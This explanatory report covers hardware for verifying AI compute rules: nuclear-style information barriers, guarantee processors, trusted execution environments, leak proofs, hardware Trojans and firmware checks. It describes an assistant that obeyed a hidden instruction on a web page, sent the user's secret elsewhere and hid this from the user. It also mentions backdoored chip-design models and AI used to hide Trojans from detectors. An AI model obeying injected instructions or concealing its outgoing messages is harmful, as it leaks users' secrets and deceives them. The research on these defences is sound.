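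A warhead inspector can watch a device for an afternoon, but inspectors can't watch 100,000 AI chips for their whole working lives. The governance device sits in the operator's building for years, so the verifier would treat it as controlled by the operator unless a sealed enclosure prevented tampering.

### Thirty years of prototypes

Kütt and Glaser reviewed the main information barriers that research teams had built by 2019. Most teams thought simplicity was important for building confidence, but few achieved it.

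| Prototype | Approach | Processor | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Attributes | Intel 186 and a reconfigurable chip | Custom |
| AMS/IB | Attributes | Intel 386 and 486 | ROM-DOS and Windows |
| NG-AMS | Attributes | PC, with a separate 8-bit chip as the barrier | Windows XP on the PC, custom on the barrier |
| TRIS | Template | 586-class PC processor | ROM-DOS |
| UK-Norway Initiative | Attributes | 8-bit ATmega2560 | Custom |
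| IBX | Template | Xilinx Zynq, 866 MHz | Linux |
| IBX II | Template | MOS 6502, 1 MHz | Apple IIe's built-in software |

AMS/IB grew out of talks between Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. It measured six attributes and needed five computers, four to collect data from the detectors and one to combine the results. Its successor, NG-AMS, ran the measurement on a single PC with Windows XP and commercial software, but its barrier was a small 8-bit chip with custom software.

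That division of labour suits the host better than the inspector. If the housing blocks every other path out, including the PC's physical emissions, the host mainly needs to know that the small chip passes only the agreed result. The inspector needs to know that the result is true, so it also has to trust Windows XP, the detector software and everything else that contributes to the measurement. An AI operator could likewise put its own simple gateway in front of a complex meter and focus its checks on the gateway.

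The UK-Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, was the first barrier project to bring together a state with nuclear weapons and one without. Norway had to gain confidence in the result without learning how to build a warhead. The project's first device detected cobalt-60, a harmless substitute for weapons material in this setting, and its second measured the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. The team designed its own circuit modules from commercially available parts and published the circuit diagrams and software. Publication lets anyone study the design, but it does not prove that the chip on a particular board contains only what its data sheet describes.

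Kütt and Glaser concluded that, after three decades of work, no team had demonstrated a viable system. A host must be willing to allow the system near a real warhead and an inspector must trust its result, but these two conditions "have never been met simultaneously". In teaching material from the following year, Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2020) still described authenticating and certifying information barriers as "extremely difficult". Makers of ordinary computer equipment have the same problem. Lawfare's annotated bibliography, *Trusted Hardware and Software*, reports that manufacturers have no generally accepted method for assuring sceptical customers that their products are trustworthy.

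### Processors too old to hide much

Kütt and Glaser proposed using a processor from the 1970s. They built IBX II around an Apple IIe home computer and its MOS 6502 processor, which has 4,237 transistors. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion, about 19 million times as many.

Kütt and Glaser give two reasons why such a chip should be easier to trust. It has so little computing power that hiding a useful extra function in it would be extremely hard. Its designers also had no reason to prepare it for spying on warhead inspections decades later, with software that nobody had yet written. Hobbyists have also photographed the 6502 at high resolution, worked out its complete circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors. Kütt and Glaser suggest that perhaps no other processor is better understood at that level.

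IBX II works as follows:

1. Each gamma ray causes a flash in a crystal, and an expansion card converts the brightness of the flash into a number from 0 to 255.
2. The computer counts how often each number occurs, until it has recorded 262,144 gamma rays. This takes two to three minutes.
3. It merges the 256 counts into 12 broad energy ranges.
4. It compares the 12 totals with those of the template and shows whether the object passes.

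For the comparison it uses the chi-squared statistic,

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)²/Tᵢ,

where Mᵢ is the measured count in range i, Tᵢ is the template's count, and the sum runs over all 12 ranges. If the two objects differ only through random variation in the counts, each range contributes about 1, so the total is around 12. Kütt and Glaser set the limit at 100 for their tests. Suppose the template has 20,000 counts in one range and the object has 21,500. That range alone contributes 1,500²/20,000 = 112.5, and the object fails.

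In the tests, a cobalt-60 source stood in for a genuine warhead, and the same source with a little caesium-137 added stood in for a fake. The device measured each 150 times, and the two sets of χ² values did not overlap. The complete program took up about 4,000 bytes and used less than 1,500 bytes of working memory.

The experiment shows that an old processor is fast enough, but it does not fully solve the trust problem, because the argument from age covers only the 6502 and not the rest of the device. The expansion cards contain a converter chip and a ready-made high-voltage module, although Kütt and Glaser say that discrete parts could replace the module. A factory still makes the 6502, so a new chip with extra circuits could pass for an old one. Kütt and Glaser suggest confirming a chip's age or using an X-ray microscope to compare its circuit with the known one.

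*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) proposes a system with no digital processors. It uses about 500 analogue components, such as resistors, capacitors and transistors, each roughly a centimetre in size. An inspector can see them without a microscope, and there is no software to check.

A 6502 processor could easily compare a monthly compute total with a limit, but it could not monitor the AI chip that produced the total. Simple electronics could therefore handle the last stage of a compute report, when the result is sent out of the building, but not the measurement itself.

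### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a template method in which no device holds the secret measurement. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead and hits a grid of detectors. Dense parts of the warhead stop more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture, like an X-ray. The detectors contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them, so people can count the hits without electronics.

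Before the measurement, the host secretly loads the detectors with bubbles that form the negative of the picture a genuine warhead would produce. Suppose a genuine warhead adds 3,000 bubbles at one position and 6,000 at another. The host loads 7,000 at the first position and 4,000 at the second. After the measurement, every detector contains 10,000 bubbles, and the inspector sees a blank picture. If a fake lets through more neutrons and adds 3,500 bubbles at the first position, the total there is 10,500. Random variation in a count of 10,000 is typically about √10,000 = 100, so an excess of 500 stands out.

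The loaded numbers must also vary at random, with the same kind of spread as the neutron counts. If the host loaded exactly 7,000 bubbles every time, only the 3,000 neutron hits would vary, with a typical spread of √3,000, or about 55. An inspector who saw enough repeated measurements could work out the secret count from that spread.

The host could try to cheat by loading the negative of a fake. It must therefore prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under inspection. If one set matches a fake, there is a 50% chance that the inspector uses it on the genuine warhead, where it produces a visible picture. A cheating host would pass five such rounds only about 3% of the time.

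*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports a laboratory demonstration with test objects. The method protects the host's secrets more completely than an electronic barrier does, because it stores no measurement that could leak. But errors in the procedure can still expose the design. For example, if a genuine warhead is slightly out of position, the two patterns don't cancel, and the remaining picture reveals part of the design.

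The method relies on neutron counts adding up without a processor. Checking a rule about AI training takes calculation, so some machine has to hold the data. The nearest equivalent is a zero-knowledge proof that the operator produces on its own computer, because no foreign device then handles the secret.

### The guarantee processor as a barrier

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, set out how a barrier for AI chips could work. Their system, flexHEG for short, combines a guarantee processor with an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. They list five kinds of data that the processor could read:

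- the AI chip's memory, which holds the weights and intermediate results
- the instructions sent to the chip
- the traffic between chips
- the chip's performance counters
- its power use

The guarantee processor checks these data on the spot and issues a signed certificate stating that the chip met the guarantee. The chip's owner receives the certificate and can choose whether to show it to anyone. This favours the operator, who can read the certificate and check its format before it leaves the building. The signature could still carry a hidden message, so it needs protection, such as a scheme that allows only one valid signature per certificate.

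The simplest option that Petrie and Aarne discuss is to have human auditors read a detailed log of all operations. This does not work as an information barrier, and they consider it suitable only where the developer accepts sharing such details. For a yes-or-no certificate, software has to replace the auditors, either by classifying the workload automatically or by checking specific claims the developer makes about it.

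Petrie and Aarne's preferred design, the *interlock*, puts the guarantee processor, or a part it controls, directly on the path that data take into and out of the AI chip. This helps the verifier because the operator can't easily feed the processor false data. The design also treats the AI chip as a black box, so the chip's manufacturer has to reveal less about how it works. But the operator has to let a foreign component handle everything that passes in or out of the chip and be able to block it. A meter that only measured power would have far less access but could certify much less.

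The component's position also determines how much data it must process. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an H100 moves about 3 terabytes per second to and from its memory, 0.9 over its fast links to neighbouring chips and 0.128 over its connection to the wider network. Encrypting this traffic would take computing power equal to roughly 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's own, respectively. An interlock at the network connection would therefore need less computing power and could be a simpler device. It would also have access to less of the operator's data, unless designers let it read the chip's memory as well, which Petrie and Aarne consider useful.

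Some versions would send far more than a certificate. Guarantee processors on different chips have to exchange encryption keys before a job starts. In one option, each processor asks an outside governance system for permission to contact a list of other chips. These requests would reveal the size and layout of every cluster and when each job began. In the other option, each processor looks up the keys in a table stored on site and sends no message. Petrie and Aarne say the first option's extra transparency could be useful for international coordination. An operator who wants to reveal only a compute total would have to insist on the local table.

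### Requirements and ways to meet them

Petrie and Aarne list 25 design goals, three of which concern back doors: the system must have no hidden means of surveillance or control, it must have no deliberate security flaws, and third parties must be able to verify that it works as expected. These are requirements for a future product. An operator can use them to decide what to demand, but meeting them poses the same certification problem that remains unsolved for warhead barriers.

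Under the proposal, the designers could build trust by publishing the processor's design, which auditors could compare with scans of randomly chosen chips. They could also use an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Its regular structure may make irregularities easier to find, and an attacker at the factory can't easily predict what each part of the chip will do. Auditors would still have to check both the published logic and the finished silicon.

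The remaining idea is to buy guarantee processors from several manufacturers, run the same program on all of them and compare their answers. With three processors, two sound ones can outvote a compromised one. This protects the verdict better than the secrets, because a false verdict requires two compromised processors but a leak requires only one, and every additional manufacturer is another possible source of a leak. The operator would need a simple voting circuit that passed on only the shared answer, and would have to ensure that the processors could not send data out any other way.

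Petrie and Aarne argue that a dedicated guarantee processor would be much easier to audit than a whole AI chip, because it can be smaller, simpler and open source. It would still be far more complex than a warhead barrier. Ideally it could double-check the work of one of the 192 main computing units on a chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A Blackwell chip package has about 208 billion transistors, so if transistor count scaled in proportion to computing power, the guarantee processor would need about a billion, roughly 250,000 times as many as a 6502.

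They wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. They also estimated that, if manufacturers built it into their chips, those chips would replace older ones in the most advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after work began. Add-on devices could arrive sooner, and existing trusted execution environments could serve in the meantime.

### Trusted execution environments

Commercial processors already offer a barrier of this kind, called a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts the protected memory so that even the operating system can't read it. In a step called attestation, the processor also computes a hash of the software inside the environment and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The recipient can compare this hash with that of a program it has reviewed.

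To use this as an information barrier, both sides would agree on a checking program. The operator would supply its training records, the program would examine them, and the environment would sign the verdict. Petrie and Aarne report that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were working in 2025 on related systems to produce credible records of how a developer trained a model. Such a record proves what the protected environment did, but it doesn't rule out that the developer also trained a model elsewhere, without the software.

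Attestation identifies a program but does not show that the program protects confidential data. Software in a protected environment can still open a network connection and send out whatever it is programmed to send. The operator therefore has to review the checking program and control what leaves the machine, as it would with a separate guarantee processor.

The barrier also depends on the manufacturer. Harack and colleagues note that all remote attestation relies on the private key in the hardware, and that serious questions remain about how secure such keys are. A manufacturer that kept copies of the keys could make an ordinary computer appear to be a protected one. If an operator sent its weights to that computer for checking, whoever controlled the computer would have them.

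Physical attacks are the other main weakness. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's version for AI chips was available in April 2025 only as an early release for single servers, and Nvidia did not claim that it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device costing less than $1,000, placed it between a server's processor and its memory modules, and recorded the encrypted traffic, which let them extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines.

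Who suffers from a physical attack depends on where the machine is. If it is in the operator's data centre, the operator could attack it, and the main danger is a false verdict. If the verifier or a cloud company controls the machine, a physical attack could expose the secrets the operator uploads to it. An operator worried about spying should therefore prefer to have the checking done in its own building, while a verifier prefers to have it done elsewhere.

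Companies still use the technology in less hostile settings despite these weaknesses. Microsoft offers a service that runs AI models in protected environments so that the provider can't read users' prompts, and OpenAI and Anthropic are working on similar systems. Petrie and Aarne think the limited protection may be enough between a company and its domestic regulator, because a major effort to break it could be hard to hide. They see it as a temporary measure between rival states until more trustworthy hardware exists.

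### A log of everything that leaves

A barrier that releases at most one bit is too strict for many uses. An AI assistant in a protected environment may need to search the web, and the search terms reveal something about the user's request. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, propose a "confine or declare" rule for such cases. User data stay in the protected environment unless the software first records exactly what it will send, to whom and why. The user can read this record at any time.

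Their system, CORDE, uses two protected environments. One runs the AI model and the other keeps the log. When the model wants to contact an outside service, the following happens:

1. The software submits the exact message, the recipient and the reason to the log.
2. The log stores the entry permanently and confirms that it has done so.
3. Only then does the software send the message. If the confirmation doesn't arrive, it sends nothing.

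The service provider operates both environments, so it might try to hide an entry from the user. To prevent this, the log numbers each user's entries consecutively and signs the latest number. If the signed number is 57, the user checks that all entries from 1 to 57 are there. The provider might also keep two logs and show the user the harmless one. The AI environment is therefore tied to a single log, identified by its public key, and the user checks that that log signed the entries.

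In a demonstration, a user told the assistant a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address without mentioning it. The assistant obeyed and told the user only the opening hours. CORDE did not prevent the leak, but it gave the user a log that showed the secret in the outgoing request.

Logging added only 0.44% to the average task duration when Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks on an H100, with an average of 18.5 calls to outside services per task. All 13,402 calls that reached the outside services matched an entry in the log. The log could store about 877 entries per second, and 10,000 AI chips each reporting hourly would produce only about three per second.

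A similar rule would suit governance hardware, with the operator in place of the user. The device would have to record every outgoing message, including error messages, licence requests and signals that it is still running, in a plain-text log that the operator could read. The operator could then compare the messages with what the agreement allows, which it can't do with copies of encrypted traffic.

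The guarantee has limits. Shiina and colleagues trust the processor manufacturers and do not consider timing and similar side channels. They also acknowledge that a provider could hide information in innocent-looking messages, but assume it won't because the log would preserve the evidence and discovery would damage its reputation. That assumption is reasonable for a company that needs customers but weak for a hostile intelligence service. If a malicious program could word each search in 1,000 plausible ways, it could hide about 10 bits in each one. At 18.5 calls per task, it could leak a 256-bit key in two tasks, even if every message were correctly logged.

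A log also reveals a leak only after it has happened. If an encryption key leaks, the operator can find it in the log and replace it, but any data an attacker has already decrypted stays exposed. The operator's own gateway should therefore check each message before it leaves, and the log can serve as evidence in a later dispute.

### Why AI chips are harder than warheads

The numbers for Kütt and Glaser's device and for a guarantee processor show how different the two tasks are.

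| | Warhead barrier (IBX II) | Guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|
| Time in use | Two to three minutes per inspection | Continuous, for years |
| Data to examine | About 262 kilobytes per inspection | Up to 3 terabytes per second on an H100 |
| Calculation | One fixed comparison of 12 numbers | General-purpose and changeable |
| Program | About 4,000 bytes | Depends on the rules, with regular updates |
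| Both sides present | Throughout the inspection | Rarely |

In less than a ten-millionth of a second, an H100's memory moves as much data as IBX II collects during a whole inspection. A processor that can keep up with even part of this traffic has to be modern and complex, which rules out Kütt and Glaser's main remedy.

Updates make certification an ongoing task. Before each use, both sides can quickly and exactly confirm that an approved program's hash hasn't changed. But a new version requires a new review of what the program does, and Brotz expects such reviews to leave some doubt. A warhead barrier might go through one review before a treaty takes effect, while a guarantee processor updated every three months, as Petrie and colleagues suggest, would need 20 in five years. A fixed program would avoid repeated reviews, but AI development changes quickly, and a rule written for today's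 training methods might soon fail to cover the work it was meant for.

A warhead barrier is also closer to Lampson's ideal of a program without memory than a compute meter is. The two sides can switch it off after each measurement, and it needs to store only the template.

Slow leaks are a greater threat to warhead measurements than to AI model weights. The 12 totals that IBX II compares contain at most about 216 bits, fewer than a typical encryption key, so even a slow leak could reveal the entire measurement. A model's weights are tens of billions of times longer, so the same leak would reveal very little of them.

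The number of devices makes inspection harder still. A treaty might need a few dozen warhead barriers, which both sides could guard between inspections. Harack and colleagues expect millions to tens of millions of AI chips of many types to be in use at once, with rapid changes at every level from the chips to the software. If each chip had its own barrier, inspectors could examine only a small share of the barriers.

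Two proposals would reduce the number of devices that both sides have to trust. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes an architecture in which neither side has to trust the other's hardware. Harack and colleagues suggest putting simple recording devices in ordinary data centres and running the complicated checks in a separate, jointly verified one. If the operator sent only random samples of its records there, each check would resemble a warhead inspection, because it would be a limited measurement in a guarded place. The operator could then focus its certification on the recorders and one building, although that building would hold any secrets the samples contained.

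## Checking the design and firmware for hidden functions

To certify a recorder or a guarantee processor, an operator has to show that it does nothing beyond what the parties agreed. *Research Needs for Secure, Trustworthy, and Reliable Semiconductors*, the report of a 2013 workshop held for chip and software experts by two American research bodies, CCC and SRC, explains that manufacturers mainly test whether a chip does what its designers intended, rather than asking "Does it do anything else?" Specifications don't help much, because they describe what a chip should do but not what it shouldn't, and are often deliberately vague about security to preserve designers' freedom.

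### Triggers that testing will miss

Suppose a meter works correctly until it receives one particular 128-bit number, and then leaks a key. There are 2^128 possible 128-bit numbers (about 3.4 × 10^38), so a laboratory that tried a billion billion per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

Random testing can't replace a complete search. If a device behaves correctly on n random inputs, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in n of all possible inputs would make it misbehave. After 100,000 clean tests, that limit is 1 in 33,000, which still allows 10^34 different trigger values. *CITADEL* (Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to write 15 hardware Trojans for five kinds of chip design, and all 15 stayed dormant through 100,000 random inputs.

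An ordinary message could carry the trigger for a hidden function in governance hardware. A verifier who knew the trigger could send it as the challenge in a location check, and to the operator it would look like any other random number. The operator can prevent this by having its gateway pick its own random number after the verifier's number arrives, then give the chip a hash of the two. The verifier can't make the hash match the trigger, but it can still tell that the reply is fresh because its own number went into the hash. Licences are harder to protect against in this way, because the chip has to receive them exactly as the regulator signed them.

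A trigger can work without any input, for example by going off when a hidden counter fills up. A 55-bit counter that goes up 1.7 billion times a second takes about eight months to fill, which is longer than most acceptance tests would last.

### Defining a leak

A mathematical proof about the design can cover every input at once, but someone first has to define what it should prove. *Noninterference* is the property that changing the secret inputs never changes what an outside observer sees. Let p stand for the public inputs, s for the secrets, and O(p, s) for everything the observer can see in each clock cycle. A device has the property if

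O(p, s₁) = O(p, s₂)

for all public inputs p and any two secrets s₁ and s₂. Because O includes the time of each output, a delay of one cycle breaks the equation just as a changed bit does. And because the equation has to hold for every p, it also has to hold for the 128-bit trigger that no tester would find.

No useful meter satisfies this strict definition, because a meter could meet it only by sending the same number whatever the workload. For example, suppose a counter adds up the operations in a chip's secret workload and sends the total at noon. If workload A takes 5 operations and workload C takes 8, the observer sees 5 or 8 depending on which one ran, so the secret has changed the output.

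*Declassification* fixes the definition by naming the information that the device may release. Let f(s) be that information, here the total. The equation then only has to hold for pairs of secrets with f(s₁) = f(s₂). Workloads A and C have different totals, so telling them apart no longer violates the definition. But if workload B also takes 5 operations and uses different weights, the observer must not be able to tell A from B.

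| Counter | Workloads compared | What the observer sees | Strict definition | With the total released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | A (5 operations) and C (8) | 5 at noon; 8 at noon | Fails | Not compared, as the totals differ |
| Honest | A and B (5 each) | 5 at noon; 5 at noon | Holds for this pair | Holds for this pair |
| Reports one cycle late if a certain weight is odd | A and B (5 each) | 5 at noon; 5 one cycle later | Fails | Fails |

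The parties can also agree to release less information. If f is only whether the total is above a limit, any two workloads below the limit must look the same to the observer. Such a proof shows that the observer learns no more than f. It does not show how much f reveals, or that the report is true. For example, if f is the total, a counter that always sent twice the total would pass.

A signature depends on a secret key, so the definition must also permit releasing the signature. If the scheme allows only one valid signature per report, the parties can permit only that signature, and the chip cannot hide a message by choosing among several valid ones.

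A device can also leak secrets through the timing of its reports. If a rule lets a meter report at any moment within an hour, the exact moment can depend on a stolen key. Lau's MIT doctoral thesis, *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts* (2026), prevents this by requiring that one fixed function determine the timing from public and released information alone. The designer can choose the function, so the specification doesn't dictate how fast the device must be. But the same function must give the device's timing whatever its secrets are, so the timing can't reveal anything about them beyond what has been released.

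### Tracking secrets through a circuit

*Information-flow tracking* is a simpler way to look for leaks. Each wire in a circuit gets a tag if secret data could have influenced it. In the simplest version, a logic gate's output gets a tag if any of its inputs has one. If no tag ever reaches one of the circuit's output wires, no secret can reach that wire through the logic. Designers can apply these rules to a design before manufacture, or build the tags into the chip and follow them while it runs.

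The rules are conservative, so they raise false alarms. If a circuit combines a secret bit with itself in an exclusive-or gate, the result is always 0 and reveals nothing, but it still gets a tag. A compute total gets one too, because the secret workload determines it. The designer therefore has to mark where the circuit may remove a tag, and a reviewer has to examine each place. Lau warns that when designers attach such permissions to individual wires, a reader needs a deep understanding of the system to know what it guarantees.

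Allaqband, S and colleagues (2026), in *KingsGuard*, built tracking into a small processor that uses RISC-V, an open instruction set. They wanted to stop a trusted execution environment from leaking secrets when the software inside it has a bug. The hardware works as follows:

- Memory holds one tag bit for every 64 bits of data, and the processor loads the tag together with the data.
- The result of a calculation gets a tag if either of the inputs has one.
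- If the program tries to store tagged data outside the protected memory, the hardware writes zeros instead.
- If the program tries to use a tagged value as an outside address, the hardware substitutes a fixed address, because the choice of address could reveal the secret.

The program still has to release its results, so its developer lists the routes through the program that may end in a release. While the program runs, the hardware keeps a running hash of its jumps and branches, and it lets tagged data out only if the hash matches a listed route. When Allaqband and colleagues planted a bug in a program that monitors power transformers, the hardware blocked the leak of unencrypted data. The protection increased the logic used on the test chip by 10.8% and slowed programs by 5.69% on average.

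An operator could use such a processor to release a compute total without releasing the weights, but the design protects against an honest developer's mistakes. A malicious developer could leave the weights untagged or list a route that releases them, so the operator would have to set the tags and routes itself. The rules that Allaqband and colleagues list for calculations, loads and stores also don't track decisions based on tagged data. A program could test a secret bit and then write an ordinary 0 or 1 to match, which copies the bit without its tag. Gate-level tracking detects this because the decision is itself a gate with a secret input. Allaqband and colleagues don't cover timing or physical attacks, and they trust the software that manages the protected environment.

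### Proofs that cover every input

A more exact method compares two copies of the same circuit. *SLED-IFV* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form. Both copies get the same public inputs but may hold different secrets, and a program called a solver tries to prove that their observable outputs always agree. The solver can't try every case because, as Lau points out, a design with only 100 one-bit memory cells can have 2^100 states.

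The solver instead looks for facts that stay true as the circuits run. For a meter, one such fact might be that the timers that schedule reports agree in both copies. The solver checks that the fact is true at the start and that no single clock cycle can make it false. If both checks pass, the fact stays true for any inputs, however long the circuits run.

Lau used a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, to prove two results about RISC-V designs. One is that programs on a particular processor, whose cores share memory, behave as if each ran on a separate machine connected to the others only through an agreed interface. The design does this by giving each core fixed turns to use the memory and clearing leftover data before a core switches to another program. A governance circuit that shared memory with an AI chip would need the same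 guarantee.

The other result concerns a single core that works on instructions in four stages, guesses which way a program will branch, and handles interrupts. It runs a representative subset of RISC-V instructions. Lau proved that it computes correctly and that its timing depends only on public information and a short list of permitted facts:

- which memory addresses the program uses
- which way it branches
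- whether a number in a multiplication is zero
- what the program writes to certain interrupt settings

The proof compares the core with a "shadow" copy that runs on dummy data and receives only the permitted facts. The timing of the two matches in every cycle, so only the permitted facts can have influenced the core's timing.

Lau then connected the hardware proof to a real program, the cipher Salsa20. An automatic analysis showed in less than a second that none of the permitted facts depended on the cipher's key or message. Together, the two proofs show that nothing an observer sees in any clock cycle depends on the key or message.

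The work also showed that Lau's original list wrongly left out the interrupt settings. These include the address the processor jumps to when an interrupt occurs, so a secret written there could change what the processor does next. Earlier research that verified software for RISC-V had missed this, and Lau found it only because the hardware proof could not be completed without including those settings.

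An operator doesn't have to trust whoever wrote such a proof, because it can run the checker itself. But the operator needs the complete design, which makers of AI chips rarely publish. A simple meter or gateway could probably run on a core of this kind. A guarantee processor that must keep up with an AI chip's memory would be far more complex, and Lau did not try to verify a high-performance processor.

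### What the proofs leave out

Lau's model of a circuit contains only zeros and ones that change with a single clock, so it leaves out temperature, radio waves and power consumption. A Trojan that signalled only through these effects would pass a check based on this model, so the operator still needs shielding and filters.

Design tools can also change a circuit after the proof. A 200-line program translates Lau's verified core into SystemVerilog, a standard language for chip designs, and nobody has verified that program. Other tools then turn the SystemVerilog description into gates and arrange them on the chip, and any of these tools could add a Trojan. According to CCC and SRC, chipmakers already use mathematical methods to check that the gates match the earlier description. An operator could repeat this check with a tool from an unrelated supplier. Confirming that the manufactured chip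 matches the final design requires inspecting the chip itself.

The specification can be wrong or too permissive. Lau's description of the instructions and their permitted leaks is about 700 lines long, short enough to review, but a mistake in it could let a leak through. Adding the proof about Salsa20 removes the need to trust this description, because it no longer appears in the final theorem. The reviewer still has to trust the model of the memory and the definition of what an observer can see. A malicious designer could also try to get a leak approved, for example by listing a diagnostic message with free-text fields as a permitted release, and the proof would then succeed despite the leak.

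### Matching the installed firmware to its source

A guarantee processor's firmware and circuits both affect what it reports. Manufacturers can publish the firmware's source code for review, but the chip runs a *binary*, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code. Reviewing the source is useful only if the installed binary was compiled from it, which Britain's evaluation centre for Huawei equipment struggled to confirm.

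Two people who compile the same source often get different binaries, because the tools record details such as the time or the names of folders. A *reproducible build* removes these differences, so that everyone who uses the same source and tools gets exactly the same file. The operator can then check the firmware in four steps:

1. It reviews the published source.
2. It compiles the source on its own computer with the agreed tools.
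3. It sets aside the manufacturer's signature on the supplied firmware and checks that the rest is identical to its own file.
4. It installs the file that it has checked.

The last step matters because a chip could misreport which firmware it runs. Even with that step, most chips start by running a small program built permanently into the silicon, which could bypass or alter the installed file, so the hardware review should cover that program. Some manufacturers also encrypt their firmware so that customers can't read it, and an agreement would have to forbid this.

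### A compiler that hides its own back door

Reproducible builds don't help if everyone's compiler contains the same malicious code. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described this attack in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His compiler added a back door when it compiled the program that checks passwords, and when it compiled a new version of itself, it added the code that made both changes. Thompson could then delete the malicious code from the compiler's source, and every later version would still contain the attack, although nobody could find it by reading the source of either program.

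David A. Wheeler developed a defence called *diverse double-compiling*. Suppose the operator wants to check compiler A, which was produced by compiling its own source with itself, and also has an unrelated compiler, T.

1. It uses T to compile A's source. The result, X, should behave as A's source prescribes, but its machine instructions differ from A's because T translates differently.
2. It uses X to compile A's source again, which gives Y.
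3. It compares Y with A.

If A contains no attack, X and A translate any program in the same way, so Y and A are identical. If Y and A differ, A may contain an attack, or the build may have recorded something harmless such as the time. T may contain other malicious code, as long as it has none that would reproduce the same attack in A. Wheeler successfully applied the method to GCC, one of the most widely used compilers.

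A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read that source. Lau's analysis of Salsa20 doesn't depend on the compiler, because it examines the finished binary. This is attractive for short programs, such as one that compares a compute total with a limit, but the analysis can't yet handle programs that respond to interrupts.

AI models that write chip designs have a weakness similar to that of Thompson's compiler. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) proposes a defence against backdoored models, which add a hardware Trojan to their code when a request contains a trigger. Reading the request would not reveal the Trojan, so reviewers have to check the model's code.

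### Why every update reopens the question

These checks apply to only one version of the firmware, so the operator would have to repeat them for every update. An attacker would need to get only one malicious version past them. Reviewers can concentrate on the lines that changed, but a small change can activate code that has been present for years.

Updates also put reviewers under time pressure. If a new version fixes a known security flaw, the flaw stays open to attack until the review ends. If chips stop working without current firmware, the review has a hard deadline. Many devices also block the installation of older versions, so that nobody can bring back a flaw the manufacturer has fixed. An operator that discovers a problem after installing an update may therefore be unable to return to the previous version.

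The operator can reduce the problem by separating the firmware that changes from the parts that control what leaves the building. Lau's isolation result holds for all programs, so new firmware on an isolated core can't read secrets on neighbouring cores. If a simple gateway with a permanent program passes on only one bit a month at a fixed time, an update to the device behind it can't raise that limit. A malicious update could still falsify the bit or use it to send one bit of a secret each month. At that rate, a 256-bit key would take more than 21 years to leak.

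### How AI changes review and concealment

AI agents can already find some back doors without seeing the source code. For *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) planted back doors in real network software, such as web servers, and gave agents the binaries and tools for analysing them. In the rankings on Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the best models found 49% of the back doors. One of these, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, also raised false alarms on 17% of clean programs, while a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% with no false alarms. The models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do considerably better.

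For an operator, the missed back doors matter more than the false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 17% would lead to three or four unnecessary investigations over 20 clean updates, which is manageable. But a reviewer that misses half of all back doors can't establish that none is present. An operator with the source code and a reproducible build has an easier task than these agents had.

Manufacturers sometimes obfuscate their code, scrambling it to make it hard to analyse. In early 2026, a customer told the security company Quarkslab that AI had made obfuscation useless. Quarkslab's *Defeating AI-assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to* describes a test in which AI agents tried to recover hidden text from increasingly well-protected binaries. Quarkslab concluded that the customer was not right, "but not entirely wrong either". Operators should still insist on readable firmware.

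AI can also help to review chip designs. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used an automated AI workflow to examine part of an AI accelerator whose design Nvidia has published. This part forwards commands to other units. In simulation, it forwarded 30 of 31 test commands without checking whether the sender had permission, and the remaining one went to an address that no unit uses. Hasan and colleagues don't call this a vulnerability, because other circuits may block unauthorised commands before they reach this part. But the result illustrates how a component can work as designed and still do more than its users expect.

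The same abilities help people who want to hide a Trojan. *TrojanGYM* (Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to insert Trojans into four kinds of design and revise them whenever a detector noticed them. Up to 68.75% escaped modern detectors. The researchers then built a better detector, which raised the detection rate on the hardest examples from 0% to 60%. *TrojanLoC* (2025) reports a score of 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed Trojans and false alarms, but its Trojans came from a synthetic collection. An attacker who adapts to the detector would probably be harder to catch.

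AI is more dependable when a separate program checks its work. Dai and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 suggest ways to simplify difficult proofs about nine circuits, but only a solver could accept a proof. On its own, the solver had failed to finish within 12 hours on two of the circuits, including Ibex, an open-source processor. With the AI's suggestions, it completed the main proofs for these two in 56 and 13 seconds. A bad suggestion could waste time but could not make a leaky circuit pass, and Dai and colleagues confirmed that the solver still caught leaks planted on purpose. An AI reviewer that only reports finding no back door gives the operator much weaker evidence, because an attacker can run the same reviewer beforehand and keep revising the back door until the reviewer misses it.

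## Inspecting finished chips for hidden circuits

A proof about a meter's design covers the file that describes its circuits, but the operator has to run a chip that someone else made from that file. Checking that the chip matches the file is a separate task, which gets harder as circuits shrink.

### How a chip can differ from its design

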